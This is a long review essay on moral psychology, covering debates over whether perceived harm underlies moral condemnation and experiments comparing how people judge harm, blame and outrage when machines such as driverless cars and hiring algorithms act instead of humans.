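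Dumbfounded participants seem to come close to this, because they admit that nobody was hurt and condemn the act anyway. But Schein and Gray deny only that there are *intuitive* harmless wrongs, and a person can sincerely agree that Julie and Mark hurt nobody while still having a lingering sense of harm. *Just wrong?* accepts that its results might fit this explanation, but cites earlier research in which a harm principle couldn't adequately account for dumbfounding. The explanation also allows participants' answers to support the theory when they call an act harmful, but not to count against it when they call the act harmless.

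The correlation between harm and impurity doesn't show that they are the same thing either, because two correlated ratings can still have different effects. In *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, both ratings predicted how wrong people thought an act was. Harm mattered about equally for acts people did to themselves and acts they did to others, but impurity mattered more for acts they did to themselves. This difference would be hard to explain if impurity were just another word for harm.

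Rottman and Young (2019) suggest another difference in their "mere-trace hypothesis," which predicts that judgments of impure acts will depend less on how much or how often the act is done than judgments of harmful acts do. For example, people hate the idea of wearing a sweater that once belonged to an unsavory person, even after a thorough wash. The slightest trace seems to contaminate the whole sweater, whereas the harm in a punch depends on how hard it lands. The sweater alone is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since a person can refuse to wear it without condemning anyone.

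On the SPSP blog, Haidt, Graham and Ditto also accuse Gray and colleagues of changing their claim when they test it. They say Gray and colleagues reduce all morality to harm in the introductions to their papers, but test only whether harm is "central", meaning more common or quicker to come to mind than other concerns, which the three critics never denied. They also criticize the evidence that liberals and conservatives share a harm-based template. The samples had only 79 to 111 people, and the researchers counted moderates as conservatives, which could have hidden a difference between the two sides. Fairness also kept appearing as a separate concern.

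Critics of the view that harm is necessary agree that people judge acts by harm more often than by any other moral foundation, at least in Western cultures. They also accept that people fill in missing victims and villains. The two sides still disagree about whether loyalty, authority and purity can produce condemnation on their own.

Recent studies don't clearly favor either theory. In *‘It’s not just immoral!’*, a 2025 study, most of the immoral behaviors violated several foundations at once, but harm had the strongest correlation with ratings of how incorrect a behavior was. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, from 2026, concludes that the evidence for exactly five foundations is mixed but the distinctions between harm, fairness and loyalty still matter.

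Some everyday wrongs don't fit well under harm or any other moral foundation. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025) compares the kinds of dilemma in a large set of posts with the vocabulary of the moral foundations. Misrepresenting something, violating someone's privacy and revealing a secret barely correlated with any foundation (below 0.1). The method is crude because it relies on a dictionary of moral words, and even dilemmas about allowing harm correlated at only 0.17 with the words for harm.

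### Harms that people accept

A boxer punches an opponent to win a match. Jen breaks up with Greg, whom she likes and has been dating for weeks, to make time for her coursework, knowing that he will be depressed. Both act intentionally and know that someone will suffer, yet most people don't think either has done anything immoral.

The psychologists Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow collected cases like these in 2022 and called them wrongless harms. Their participants agreed that Jen and the boxer put their own interests first, but denied that either did anything morally wrong. *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing* (Kürthy and Sousa, 2024) reports that Royzman and Borislow concluded that moral judgments are "far too capricious, complex, conflicting, and context-dependent" to follow a single template.

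A supporter of dyadic morality could reasonably answer that the other boxer isn't a vulnerable victim because he agreed to fight, and that Jen doesn't want to hurt Greg. But the boxer can be injured as easily as anyone else, so the definition of "vulnerable" now has to include whether someone consented or deserved to be hit. Surgery, punishment and self-defense require similar adjustments, and there are many such ordinary cases in which people knowingly hurt others and observers accept it.

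Kürthy and Sousa think these cases lack injustice. In their "deflationary" model, people condemn someone for causing harm when they think that person caused it unjustly, which roughly means without giving other people's interests the weight they deserve. Royzman and Borislow hadn't asked their participants about injustice, so Kürthy and Sousa ran the test again with that question included.

In their first study, 301 Americans each read two of six stories and answered yes-or-no questions about whether the main character had foreseen the harm, had acted unjustly or unfairly, and had done something morally wrong. In all but 33 of the 602 responses, participants recognized that the character had foreseen the harm, but they denied any injustice in roughly four out of five answers.

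People who saw more injustice in an act also tended to judge it more wrong, with correlations ranging from 0.42 for the breakup to 0.85 for the boxing match (1 would be a perfect match). Perceived injustice predicted wrongness in all six stories, but foreseen harm did so in only two. This comparison favors injustice, however, because nearly everyone gave the same answer about foreseen harm. That answer could therefore hardly explain why they disagreed about wrongness.

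The second study is more informative because Kürthy and Sousa changed the stories, writing a just and an unjust version of four of them. Each of the 888 participants read one version of one story. The table shows how strongly the change affected the answers to each question, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Story | What made the act unjust | Effect on "unjust" | Effect on "morally wrong" |
|---|---|---:|---:|
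| Breakup | Jen gives no explanation, although Greg has always been considerate | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Chess | An experienced, dishonest player tricks a naive one into an easy game | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Firing | A successful boss drops hard-working employees for slightly more profit | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Boxing | The boxer uses an illegal punch | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The versions that seemed more unjust also seemed more wrong, and the more a rewrite affected perceived injustice, the more it affected judgments of wrongness. But the more unjust versions may also have seemed more harmful, which could explain part of the effect. A naive chess player is an easier victim than an experienced one, and being left without a word probably hurts more than being left with an explanation. About 97% of participants said the character could foresee the harm, but Kürthy and Sousa didn't ask them how severe it was.

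Royzman and Borislow (2023) reply that people also accept some injustices, so injustice can't be the missing condition either. They say all of Kürthy and Sousa's results fit their own theory, the Database of Exemplars, which explains judgments by particular examples instead of a general rule. But such a theory can fit almost any set of judgments unless it specifies in advance which examples people will use.

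In Kürthy and Sousa's own data, "unjust but not wrong" made up 12% of answers to a story in which saving a life leads to someone else's undeserved death, and 7 to 8% of answers about the breakup. Kürthy and Sousa think these participants meant that the outcome was unjust, not the person. For example, Greg doesn't deserve to be miserable, but Jen isn't treating him unjustly by leaving. This is plausible, but they refined their theory this way after seeing the answers, and their question didn't distinguish between the two meanings.

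Both sides of the dispute over injustice agree that harm alone isn't enough to make an act wrong. If wrongness depended only on how much suffering an agent knowingly caused, breaking up with someone who loves you would be seriously wrong.

### Harm compared with injustice and impurity

Jared Piazza, Sousa and colleagues had already compared the rival explanations directly, in work that Kürthy and Sousa cite as their case against dyadic morality. Piazza's group thought earlier studies had favored harm because the word "harmful" itself suggests wrongdoing, so they asked instead whether an act had caused pain or affected someone's well-being. They asked separately whether it was unjust, unfair, selfish or dishonest.

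In one study, 155 Americans described a wrong they had recently witnessed or heard about, such as theft, deception, killing or rudeness. Both injustice and harm predicted how wrong they thought the act was, with standardized weights of 0.48 for injustice and 0.29 for harm. Impurity, disrespect for authority and disloyalty did not reliably improve the prediction. But people asked to remember a recent wrong seldom mention incest or treason, so this method probably underestimates how much those three factors matter.

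Three further studies therefore gave all participants the same ten stories, two for each moral foundation. All ratings were on seven-point scales. Each number below is the change in the wrongness rating when one of the other ratings rises by one point and the rest stay the same.

| Perceived feature | 206 Americans, asked how "wrong" | 251 Americans, asked how "morally wrong" | 414 Greek students, asked how "wrong" |
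|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Injustice | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Impurity | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Harm (pain or reduced well-being) | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Disrespect for authority | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Disloyalty | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Injustice had the largest weight in predicting wrongness in all three studies. Harm had a much smaller weight, but it was reliably above zero. Disrespect for authority mattered only in Greece, and disloyalty didn't matter overall in any of the studies, which is a problem for Moral Foundations Theory. The most awkward result for dyadic morality is that impurity had more than twice the weight of harm. In the first American group, injustice predicted wrongness in every story except the one about consensual incest.

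However, this comparison may favor injustice as much as earlier ones favored harm. "Unjust" and "dishonest" are already moral criticisms, while "caused someone pain" can also describe routine dental work. A rating that is partly moral should predict moral judgments better. Kürthy and Sousa acknowledge a similar problem in their own results, which may only show that "unjust harm" is a typical meaning of "morally wrong".

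The dispute matters for the hiring algorithm that marks down women. Its harm is hard to see, but treating applicants differently because of their sex is a clear injustice. If perceived injustice is the main reason people condemn an act, they are likely to condemn the algorithm even if they can't picture an applicant suffering.

### Does a harm rating just repeat the moral judgment?

Dyadic morality defines harm as something people perceive, which helps it explain cultural differences but also leaves it open to the objection that it is circular. If people call an act harmful because they already think it is wrong, a strong correlation between ratings of harm and wrongness shows only that they use the two words in similar ways.

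The economist Arnold Kling, who reviewed *Outraged* for Econlib, calls Gray's claim "a tautology, not a theory". Kling thinks we could redescribe any moral stand as a wish to prevent people from deliberately hurting each other, and still not know why anyone took it. The explanation would then come from people's assumptions about who is vulnerable, and Kling asks where those come from. Soccer fans, for instance, believe a fallen player is hurt if he is on their team and faking if he isn't. Kling takes this as a sign that group loyalty affects moral judgment by influencing whom people see as a victim.

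*Why are we all outraged*, a more favorable review from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, strongly recommends the book as a guide to talking across political divides. The book's practical advice could be useful even if harm is only one of several causes of moral judgment.

The charge of circularity is strongest against studies that ask the same people how harmful and how wrong an act is. To avoid it, researchers have to vary the facts about harm without hinting at a moral verdict, and see whether judgments change. They also have to keep other possible causes, such as disgust and injustice, constant and decide in advance what results would count against the theory.

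Pratt and colleagues, including Gray, did some of this. In one experiment, 196 Americans read about Jordan, who goes to a crowded festival while ill. A doctor has told Jordan either that the illness is extremely contagious or that it poses no risk to others. Jordan also either looks healthy or is covered in oozing boils. Each participant read one of the four combinations and rated how much they saw the behavior as a moral issue.

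The risk of infection accounted for 34% of the variation in these ratings, and the boils for only 0.2%. Because each participant read a randomly chosen story, the experiment avoids the simplest form of circularity. The result also counts against the idea that disgust alone makes an act a moral issue, at least for illness. However, many people would feel sorry for someone with boils without finding that person impure in the way they find incest impure.

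Pratt and colleagues then asked 282 people about Jordan's use of a sleep medication, which most people don't consider a moral matter. The same participants next learned that starting or stopping such medication either caused or prevented 2,000 traffic deaths a year. Changing the consequences for others again made participants see the behavior as more of a moral issue.

These experiments don't measure wrongness, though. Someone can consider an act a moral issue because it is admirable, as the versions about preventing deaths were meant to show. The nonsense-verb experiment with John and Mary is a better test of condemnation, but its bare sentences leave out the context that normally makes harm acceptable.

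None of these experiments separates harm from injustice. When Jordan knowingly exposes strangers to a disease, Jordan both endangers them and treats them unfairly by putting a day out ahead of their health. A better experiment could return to the boxing match and independently vary whether the punch is legal and whether it leaves a bruise or is likely to break the opponent's jaw. If harm matters by itself, the more dangerous punch should seem more wrong even when it is legal. If harm matters only when it is unjust, the danger should make a difference only when the punch is illegal. Kürthy and Sousa varied the legality, and Pratt and colleagues varied the danger, but nobody in this dispute has varied both.

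The research has at least made the theory easier to refute. In 2015 Schein and Gray counted harm to the self, the soul, the family and society, which makes it hard to name an act that harms nothing. But in a survey of 700 Americans, Pratt and colleagues found that only perceived harm to specific other people predicted whether someone saw health as a moral matter. Perceived harm to oneself or to society did not reliably predict this, although the researchers had expected both to. If the same is true outside health, supporters of the theory can no longer explain why people condemn a private act just by showing that people think it harms the person who does it.

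*Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts* narrows the idea of harm further, to intentional harm by another group against innocent members of one's own. The few earlier studies of how people come to see a divisive issue as moral had treated harm as negative consequences in general, and found no clear evidence that it mattered. But when people saw strong signs of this intentional harm, they consistently became more likely to see the issue as moral. This supports the theory's emphasis on an agent and a victim, but it is also compatible with Kling's point about loyalty, because the victims belonged to the participants' own group.

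### Blame without harm or a full mind

Pizarro and Tannenbaum (2012) argued early on in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy* that the dyadic template leaves out too many cases. They say their own research includes cases in which people judge clearly harmless acts to be wrong, or blame someone who lacks the capacities of a normal moral agent.

Some cases without harm are easy for the theory to explain. If Jenny tries to burn her partner's hand and the partner happens to let go, observers still condemn her because she intended to hurt someone. It is harder to explain reactions to someone who bets that an earthquake will strike a distant city. The bet doesn't make the earthquake more likely, but many people would think badly of the person for hoping to profit from it. They may be judging what the bet reveals about the gambler's character rather than any damage it causes. A supporter of the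 theory could say that observers imagine the earthquake's victims and connect them to the bet. That could be true, but it needs separate evidence. Otherwise, the theory will again explain every exception by assuming that people see harm.

The cases in which the wrongdoer lacks a full mind challenge a different part of the template. People sometimes blame toddlers, animals and machines, so blame doesn't always require an agent who can plan and understand. Kupfer and colleagues think moral judgments range from those that depend entirely on what the wrongdoer was thinking to those that are "effectively mind-blind". Laws that hold a company liable for a dangerous product, even if nobody there knew about the danger, are close to the mind-blind end.

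Under dyadic completion, people would attribute the missing mind to a driverless car, so those who blame the car most should also attribute the most intention to it. If people instead judge the car without considering whether it has a mind, they could blame it heavily and still say it intended nothing. But evidence about blame can't by itself refute a theory of how people judge wrongness.

### What survives the criticism

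Perceived harm isn't sufficient for people to judge an act wrong, because they accept many harms they think are fair, deserved or agreed to. Nobody has shown that it is necessary either. Impurity and injustice both predict condemnation even after researchers account for pain and well-being, and people may see victims in "harmless" acts because they already disapprove of them.

According to the evidence, learning that someone is intentionally hurting another person, or knowingly putting others in danger, makes people more likely to condemn the act or treat it as a moral issue. This happens even when they have never heard of the act, and it doesn't depend on finding the act disgusting. Harm to others is probably also the most common reason for condemnation, at least in Western countries, as even the main proponents of Moral Foundations Theory accept.

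## Is the same act seen as more harmful when a machine does it?

Researchers test whether people see more harm in a machine's act by telling the same story twice and changing only whether a person or a machine acts. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) did this with dozens of stories and 5,904 American participants. Most of the direct evidence on how harmful a machine's act seems comes from these experiments.

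The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people complete small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned each one to read stories about either humans or machines. Each participant read seven or eight stories, no two of them very similar, and between 150 and 200 people rated each version of a story.

### The same accident with and without a driver

In one story, a driver digging up a site for a new building doesn't notice a grave and digs through it, and human remains turn up later. In the other version, an autonomous excavator does the digging. Participants rated the autonomous excavator's action as more harmful and more morally wrong than the driver's, and saw more intention in it. They also liked the driver more and were less willing to promote the machine to a job with more responsibility.

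The damage to the grave is the same in both versions, so participants can't have been rating only the damage. Many may not have seen the story as mainly about harm. When the researchers asked people to pick words that described it, about 40% of the choices concerned purity (such as "indecent"), 25% fairness, and only 20% harm.

Four stories about traffic accidents have more obvious victims. In each, a driver or a driverless car is working for a supermarket chain. In two of them, the vehicle hits a pedestrian who runs, or a dog that jumps, in front of it on a sunny day. In the other two, it swerves to avoid a falling tree on a windy day, loses control, and seriously injures a pedestrian or a dog on the sidewalk.

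According to *How Humans Judge Machines*, participants saw these accidents as more harmful when the car had no driver. The difference was small in most stories but large in the one where the car swerves away from the tree and injures the pedestrian. Participants also liked the human driver more, thought the driver had acted more rightly, and were more likely to say they would have done the same. They had a slight tendency to see the driverless car's action as more intentional, although something outside the car had set off every accident.

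The researchers put all ratings on scales from 0 to 1. For these accidents, average ratings were below 0.3 for intention and between 0.4 and 0.75 for harm. On the wrongness scale, 0 means extremely right, 0.5 neutral and 1 extremely wrong. In unlucky accidents of this kind, people on average rated the human's action as slightly right (below 0.5) and the machine's as slightly wrong (above 0.5). Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, add that Hidalgo's participants also held the driverless car more responsible than the driver.

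These ratings go against the simplest prediction of dyadic morality, that an agent with less of a mind should seem to do less harm. A supporter of the theory could reply that participants also attributed slightly more intention to the car, so perceived harm and perceived intention still rose together.

### When the machine looked worse

In one story, a tsunami is approaching a coastal town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm has to choose between trying to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success, and saving half the town for certain. When the story ended with a failed attempt to save everyone and many deaths, participants considered the algorithm's decision more harmful and less moral than the politician's, even though they thought the two were equally intentional.

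In another ending, the politician or algorithm decides to save half the town, and participants rated the two equally on harm and morality. When the attempt to save everyone succeeded, participants gave the politician more credit than the algorithm. The results were similar when the disaster was a forest fire or a hurricane.

The table shows which version of a story participants rated higher on each question.

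| Story | More harmful | More wrong | More intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digging up a grave | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Traffic accidents | Machine | Machine | Machine, slightly |
| Tsunami, attempt to save everyone fails | Machine | Machine | Equal |
| Tsunami, half the town saved | Equal | Equal | Human |
| University admissions biased against Black or Hispanic applicants | Human | Human | Human |

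*How Humans Judge Machines* concludes that people tend to see machines' actions as more harmful and immoral than humans' in scenarios involving physical harm, but tend to judge humans more harshly in scenarios involving unfairness.

The rule about physical harm has exceptions in both directions. When a politician or an algorithm saves half the town, thousands of people are abandoned, but participants rated the two the same. The excavator story is an exception even though nobody gets hurt in it. In another, a central bank manager or an algorithm raises interest rates by 1.25 percent, after which stock markets fall and unemployment rises. Participants thought this was more harmful and more wrong when the algorithm did it, although the damage was economic.

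In most of these stories, the driver, politician or bank manager does something defensible that turns out badly through bad luck. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo similarly writes that people were less forgiving of machines in accidental scenarios, especially those that led to physical harm.

Bad luck doesn't fully explain the judgments either. In one story, a demolition crew fails to notice an American flag still flying over an old school, and the machinery shreds it. Participants judged this about the same whether the crew were construction workers or autonomous machines. In another, a police officer or an AI vision system in a subway station confronts a man who matches the description of a known terrorist, and shoots him when he reaches for his identification. He turns out to be a foreign businessman. Participants considered this more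 wrong when the AI did it. The researchers classify the shooting as accidental manslaughter, although the officer or AI fires intentionally, having mistaken the man for the terrorist.

Participants judged humans more harshly than machines in several other stories. They thought it was more wrong for a human cleaner to wipe the bathroom floor with an old national flag than for a robot to do so, and they saw the cleaner's act as much more intentional. They also judged a songwriter who plagiarized lyrics slightly more harshly than an AI that did the same. They judged the marketer and the AI system about equally for three advertisements that shocked the public, but held the company more responsible when an AI had made the ad. On discrimination, Hidalgo says in City Journal's *Man Judging Machine* that people mostly judge biased humans and machines "quite similarly", and the differences that did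 appear favored the machines.

Hidalgo's team also repeated an earlier experiment involving deaths and found that participants blamed the human more. In the scenario, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine can let a runaway train kill four miners or divert it so that it kills one. When the single miner had no connection to the repairman or robot, participants gave the repairman an average of 45 points of blame out of 100 and the robot 37. Unlike in the main experiments, each of the 711 participants judged both the human and the robot, so some may have adjusted one answer in light of the other. The researchers asked about wrongness and blame but not about harm.

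The experiments have some general weaknesses. All the participants lived in the United States and were reacting to short fictional stories. Those who read about machines read several stories in a row, most of them about something going wrong, and finished the survey more worried about AI than those who read about humans. The earlier stories may have made them judge the machines in later ones more harshly. The exact size of the differences is also hard to determine, because the book presents the average ratings in charts, and Chu and colleagues report that the original data were not available for comparison with their own.

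### Crashes caused by a driver or by software

Nobody makes an obvious mistake in the falling-tree story, but Liu and Du (2022) studied a different kind of crash in *Blame attribution asymmetry in human–automation cooperation*. A human driver and an automated driving system shared control of a semi-automated car. In one experiment, 325 Chinese participants read a simulated news report about a crash that killed a pedestrian. Half of the reports attributed the crash to the driver and half to the automated system.

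*People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that participants judged a crash to be more severe and less acceptable when the automated system had caused it, whether the victim was injured or killed. They also felt more negatively about such a crash and thought the victim should receive more compensation. They blamed the automated system and its manufacturer more than the driver, and thought the system and manufacturer had done more to cause the victim's death.

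The severity ratings are the closest thing in this work to a measure of perceived harm. A death is the same physical outcome whether a computer or a person was driving, so participants must have been rating more than that outcome. But severity applies to the whole crash, so a participant could think a software failure is more serious because thousands of other cars may have the same software, without thinking that it hurt this victim any more.

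Chu and colleagues, including Liu, wrote a new crash story modeled on the one about the falling tree. Either a human driver or a fully automated vehicle swerves to avoid another vehicle that suddenly changes lanes. The swerving vehicle goes out of control and kills a pedestrian on the sidewalk. In November 2023, 259 Chinese participants each read one version and answered the same three questions that Liu and Du had used. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis after seeing the data.

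The table gives the average answers in both experiments on a scale from 1 to 10. The figures for Liu and Du come from a re-analysis of their data by Chu and colleagues.

| Experiment and question | Machine side | Human driver | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Liu and Du, semi-automated car** | | | |
| Blame | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.27 |
| Causal responsibility | 7.90 | 7.22 | 0.36 |
| Negative feeling | 7.81 | 7.04 | 0.42 |
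| **Chu and colleagues, fully automated car** | | | |
| Blame | 6.73 | 5.24 | 0.59 |
| Causal responsibility | 6.82 | 6.08 | 0.30 |
| Negative feeling | 7.38 | 7.43 | −0.02 |

The machine side received more blame in both experiments, and the difference was about three times as large in the newer one (1.49 points against 0.50). But participants in the newer experiment felt no worse about the automated car's crash than about the human driver's, so how upset they were doesn't explain why they blamed the machine side more.

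The human driver received 7.42 points of blame in the experiment where he or she caused the crash, and 5.24 in the one where the driver swerved because of someone else's lane change, a drop of more than two points. Blame for the machine side fell by only 1.19 points. This looks like the pattern in Hidalgo's accident stories, in which people excused an unlucky human more readily than an unlucky machine, but the comparison is rough because the experiments used different participants and different kinds of car.

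### A manufacturer on only one side

The blame question differed between the two conditions. Participants who read about a human driver rated how much the driver should be blamed. Those who read about the machine rated "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together, and the Chinese word for "manufacturer" implies a company. The study therefore compared blame for one person with blame for software and a company combined.

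Rating the car and its manufacturer together could easily increase the machine's rating. The driver had a moment to react, but the manufacturer had years to test its car for sudden lane changes and could have delayed selling it. Someone who thinks software can't deserve blame can still give the pair an 8 because of the company. The human driver's car also had a manufacturer, and the driver in the newer story was working for a supermarket chain, but the question about the driver mentioned neither company.

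The result is therefore good evidence that people blame someone or something on the machine side more than they blame a human driver, but it doesn't show that they blame the machine itself more. Researchers could test that by asking every participant to rate separately how much they blame the driver or driving system, the manufacturer and the vehicle's owner.

Hidalgo's experiments don't have this problem, because the questions about harm, intention and wrongness concerned only the driver or only the driverless car. But a car that swerves away from a falling tree has done roughly what a careful driver would do, so we can learn little from the story about how people judge a car that fails to recognize a pedestrian. Hidalgo and colleagues mention earlier research in which people blamed drivers more than autonomous vehicles. They argue that this doesn't contradict their results, because the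 crashes in their stories have outside causes rather than mistakes behind them.

In Liu and Du's study, the automated system caused the crash, and the machine side received more blame, but only in a joint rating with the manufacturer. Chu and colleagues again used a story about bad luck and didn't ask their human participants how harmful the swerve was. Researchers could test perceived harm by comparing a car that plainly misreads the road with a human driver who makes the same mistake, and asking participants how harmful the driving was before mentioning any company.

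### The same questions put to language models

Chu and colleagues also tested whether large language models give the same answers as people. They gave the stories to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, treating each new chat as a separate participant. They wrote the new crash story partly because the models' training text could have included Hidalgo's stories, or people's reactions to them, but was unlikely to include the new one.

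Both models gave higher harm ratings to Hidalgo's four traffic accidents when the car was driverless. The average difference was 0.08 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 also rated the driverless car's action as less morally right, while GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference. Unlike Hidalgo's participants, GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as less intentional than the human driver's.

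On the new story, GPT-4's average blame rating was 6.72 for the machine side and 3.80 for the human driver. The effect is very large (*d* = 3.05), partly because GPT-4's answers varied so little from one chat to the next. The human participants' ratings were more than twice as spread out.

The models' answers also suggest that wording matters. When asked whether the driverless car was responsible, GPT-3.5 rated the car lower than the human driver in all four of Hidalgo's accidents, and GPT-4 did so in two. When the question about the new crash combined the driving system with its manufacturer, both models rated the machine side higher than the human driver. Liu and Du's story used the same combined wording, and GPT-4 again rated the machine side higher, but GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference. Chu and colleagues think the models may have divided responsibility between the car and its developers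 when the question named only the car, and had no need to when it also named the manufacturer. The stories and exact questions differed too, so this isn't a clean test of the wording, and people may not respond as the models did.

The results come from two 2023 chatbots that have long since been replaced, and a current model could answer questions about a crash quite differently.

### Other experiments on blame

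*Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, published by Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues in January 2026, reports three experiments on maneuvers that a sensible driver might make to avoid danger or keep traffic moving, such as crossing a solid line to let an ambulance through. When the maneuver was illegal, participants blamed a driverless car more than a human driver who did the same thing, and trusted it less. When it was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was.

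The driverless car doesn't always get more blame. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compared human and autonomous drivers in six crashes, keeping all other details the same. The autonomous vehicle received more blame and less trust in five of the crashes, but the result sharply reversed in the sixth. The researchers attribute these judgments to what people believe the vehicle can do. The choice of crash can therefore decide which side gets more blame, so an experiment with a single crash can't establish a general rule.

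These experiments measured blame and trust, so they support Hidalgo's findings about harm only indirectly. Someone may blame a driverless car more because it broke the law, yet not think that it did more harm.

People also judge humans and machines differently when the wrong is deliberate. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), researchers told participants about a human and an AI that make money by hacking into banks. In the simplest versions, one tells the other to hack the accounts, and the other does it. Participants considered the human more blameworthy and more of a cause than the AI in both roles. They also thought the human was better able to foresee the outcome.

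Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, found a similar contrast with wrongs based on real events. People described the AI as programmed, and so as not intending what happened. They saw the humans as acting intentionally, and either held them fully responsible or excused them for making a mistake. That excuse can apply to a driver who has an accident, but not to someone who robs a bank.

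## Why does wrongdoing by an algorithm often provoke less anger than the same wrongdoing by a person?

Amazon once built a program to screen job applicants that learned to mark down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain" or the names of women's colleges. When the public learned about the program in 2018, Amazon had already abandoned it and said it had never used it, but people were still outraged. Walmart had also faced accusations that it systematically discriminated against women in pay and promotion, and its case seemed to cause more anger than Amazon's.

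In eight experiments on hiring, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people are usually less angry about discrimination by an algorithm than about the same discrimination by a person. They call this the algorithmic outrage deficit in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2023).

Bigman and colleagues expected people to be less angry at a biased hiring algorithm than at a biased manager, although more anger would also have made sense. A biased program can turn away thousands of women, while a manager might turn away hundreds. People also tend to condemn unusual acts more than common ones, and few companies left hiring to algorithms at the time. Bigman and colleagues expected less anger because they thought people wouldn't see an algorithm as prejudiced. In their terms, a manager who knows that he is rejecting women has an intention, and his motive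 is why he rejects them. A dislike of women is a particularly bad motive.

### Less prejudice and less anger

In the basic story, a fictional company named AeonTech gets many applications from women for software engineering jobs but hires almost none of them. An audit traces the problem to the first stage of hiring, where either a human resources (HR) specialist or a self-learning algorithm gives each application one to five stars. Women systematically get fewer stars than men, and the executives who make the final decision see only the top-rated applications.

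In the first experiment, 230 Americans each read one of the two versions and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with statements such as "is sexist" or "dislikes women" about the specialist or the algorithm. Agreement averaged 72 for the specialist and 54 for the algorithm. Participants also saw the algorithm's ratings as less discriminatory (80 against 89), although both groups were told plainly that women got lower ratings than men.

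Another 770 Americans read nearly the same story and also rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were. The table includes their answers and the main comparisons from three later experiments.

| Participants and rating | Scale | Algorithm | Human | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 770 Americans, perceived prejudice | 0–100 | 59.4 | 74.7 | 0.58 |
| 770 Americans, outrage | 0–100 | 61.1 | 73.4 | 0.42 |
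| 155 Norwegian technology workers, outrage | 1–7 | 6.16 | 6.60 | 0.34 |
| US and Canadian adults, outrage | 1–7 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.28 |
| 225 men, company's legal liability | 0–100 | 49.1 | 66.6 | 0.61 |

An average outrage of 61 out of 100 is still substantial. Algorithms provoke less outrage than people do, but most of the differences are small to medium.

In the American study, the first 240 participants showed no reliable difference in outrage, so Bigman and colleagues registered a plan to recruit more and continued to about 800. Adding participants after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely, but the difference in the full sample remained significant after a statistical correction. Five further experiments also found less outrage at algorithms, for discrimination by race and age as well as gender. Effect sizes ranged from 0.26 to 0.80, and the smallest came from by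 far the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to roughly match the UK population. The typical effect may therefore be nearer the bottom of that range.

Those five experiments combined outrage with ratings of how unjust, immoral and wrong the discrimination was, so their results can't separate anger from a judgment of wrongness. The same is true of the experiment with Norwegian technology workers. The workers imagined that either an AI program or an HR specialist named Mr. Davie had controlled hiring at their company for two years and penalized résumés containing the word "women's". Workers who rated their knowledge of AI as average or above were less outraged by the program than by Mr. Davie. Those who rated it well below average showed no difference. Ignorance of how algorithms work therefore doesn't seem to explain the lower outrage at algorithms.

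### Does a missing motive explain the missing anger?

Bigman and colleagues first tested their explanation with mediation. Among the 770 Americans, perceived prejudice was 15.3 points lower for the algorithm than for the specialist. Each extra point of perceived prejudice went with about 0.85 more points of outrage, after taking into account which version people had read. The difference in outrage that prejudice could account for was therefore

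15.3 × 0.85 ≈ 13.0 points.

The actual difference was 12.3 points, so perceived prejudice could statistically account for all of it. When the researchers also included perceived intention in the calculation, both perceptions seemed to contribute, but perceived prejudice contributed more.

As with any mediation test, though, the causation could be reversed. Someone already furious at a hiring program may express that anger by agreeing that the program "dislikes women".

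People might also be less angry at the algorithm because they trust its data. In the first experiment, participants rated it about twice as objective as the specialist (51 against 25), a larger difference than the one in prejudice. If they thought the algorithm had discovered that men really were better candidates, they would have less reason to be angry. In a later experiment, Bigman and colleagues asked participants whether men are statistically better at math than women. Agreement averaged about 20 out of 100 whether a person or an algorithm had discriminated, so there was no sign that people took the algorithm's ratings as evidence about women's ability. But the researchers didn't test whether objectivity explained the difference in outrage.

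Another experiment provided a stronger test by directly changing the apparent motive. In it, 783 people from the United States and Canada imagined that the discrimination had happened at Amazon. Some learned that the program came from a company founded and run by men, where 95% of the programmers were men and men were systematically paid more. Others learned that it came from a company founded and run by women, which employed equal numbers of men and women and paid them the same.

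| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---:|---:|
| HR specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Program from a company known for sexism | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Program with no information about its makers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Program from a company known for equality | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The program from the sexist company caused as much outrage as the HR specialist, so the deficit disappeared. The makers' reputation changed outrage by 0.87 points, while replacing the specialist with a program whose makers weren't described changed it by only 0.33. The smaller difference became reliable only after the researchers doubled the sample.

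Because the computer assigned the descriptions at random, this is better evidence than the mediation test. But as Bigman and colleagues acknowledge, people may have disliked the sexist company and therefore judged everything connected with it more harshly. They would then be angrier without seeing any motive in the program itself.

The next experiment left the algorithm's makers out of the story to try to rule out their influence. All 737 participants read about an algorithm that gave women lower ratings. Half read that it was "just like a human being" with its own tastes and opinions, and half that it was a tool that did calculations. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage was 52 in both groups.

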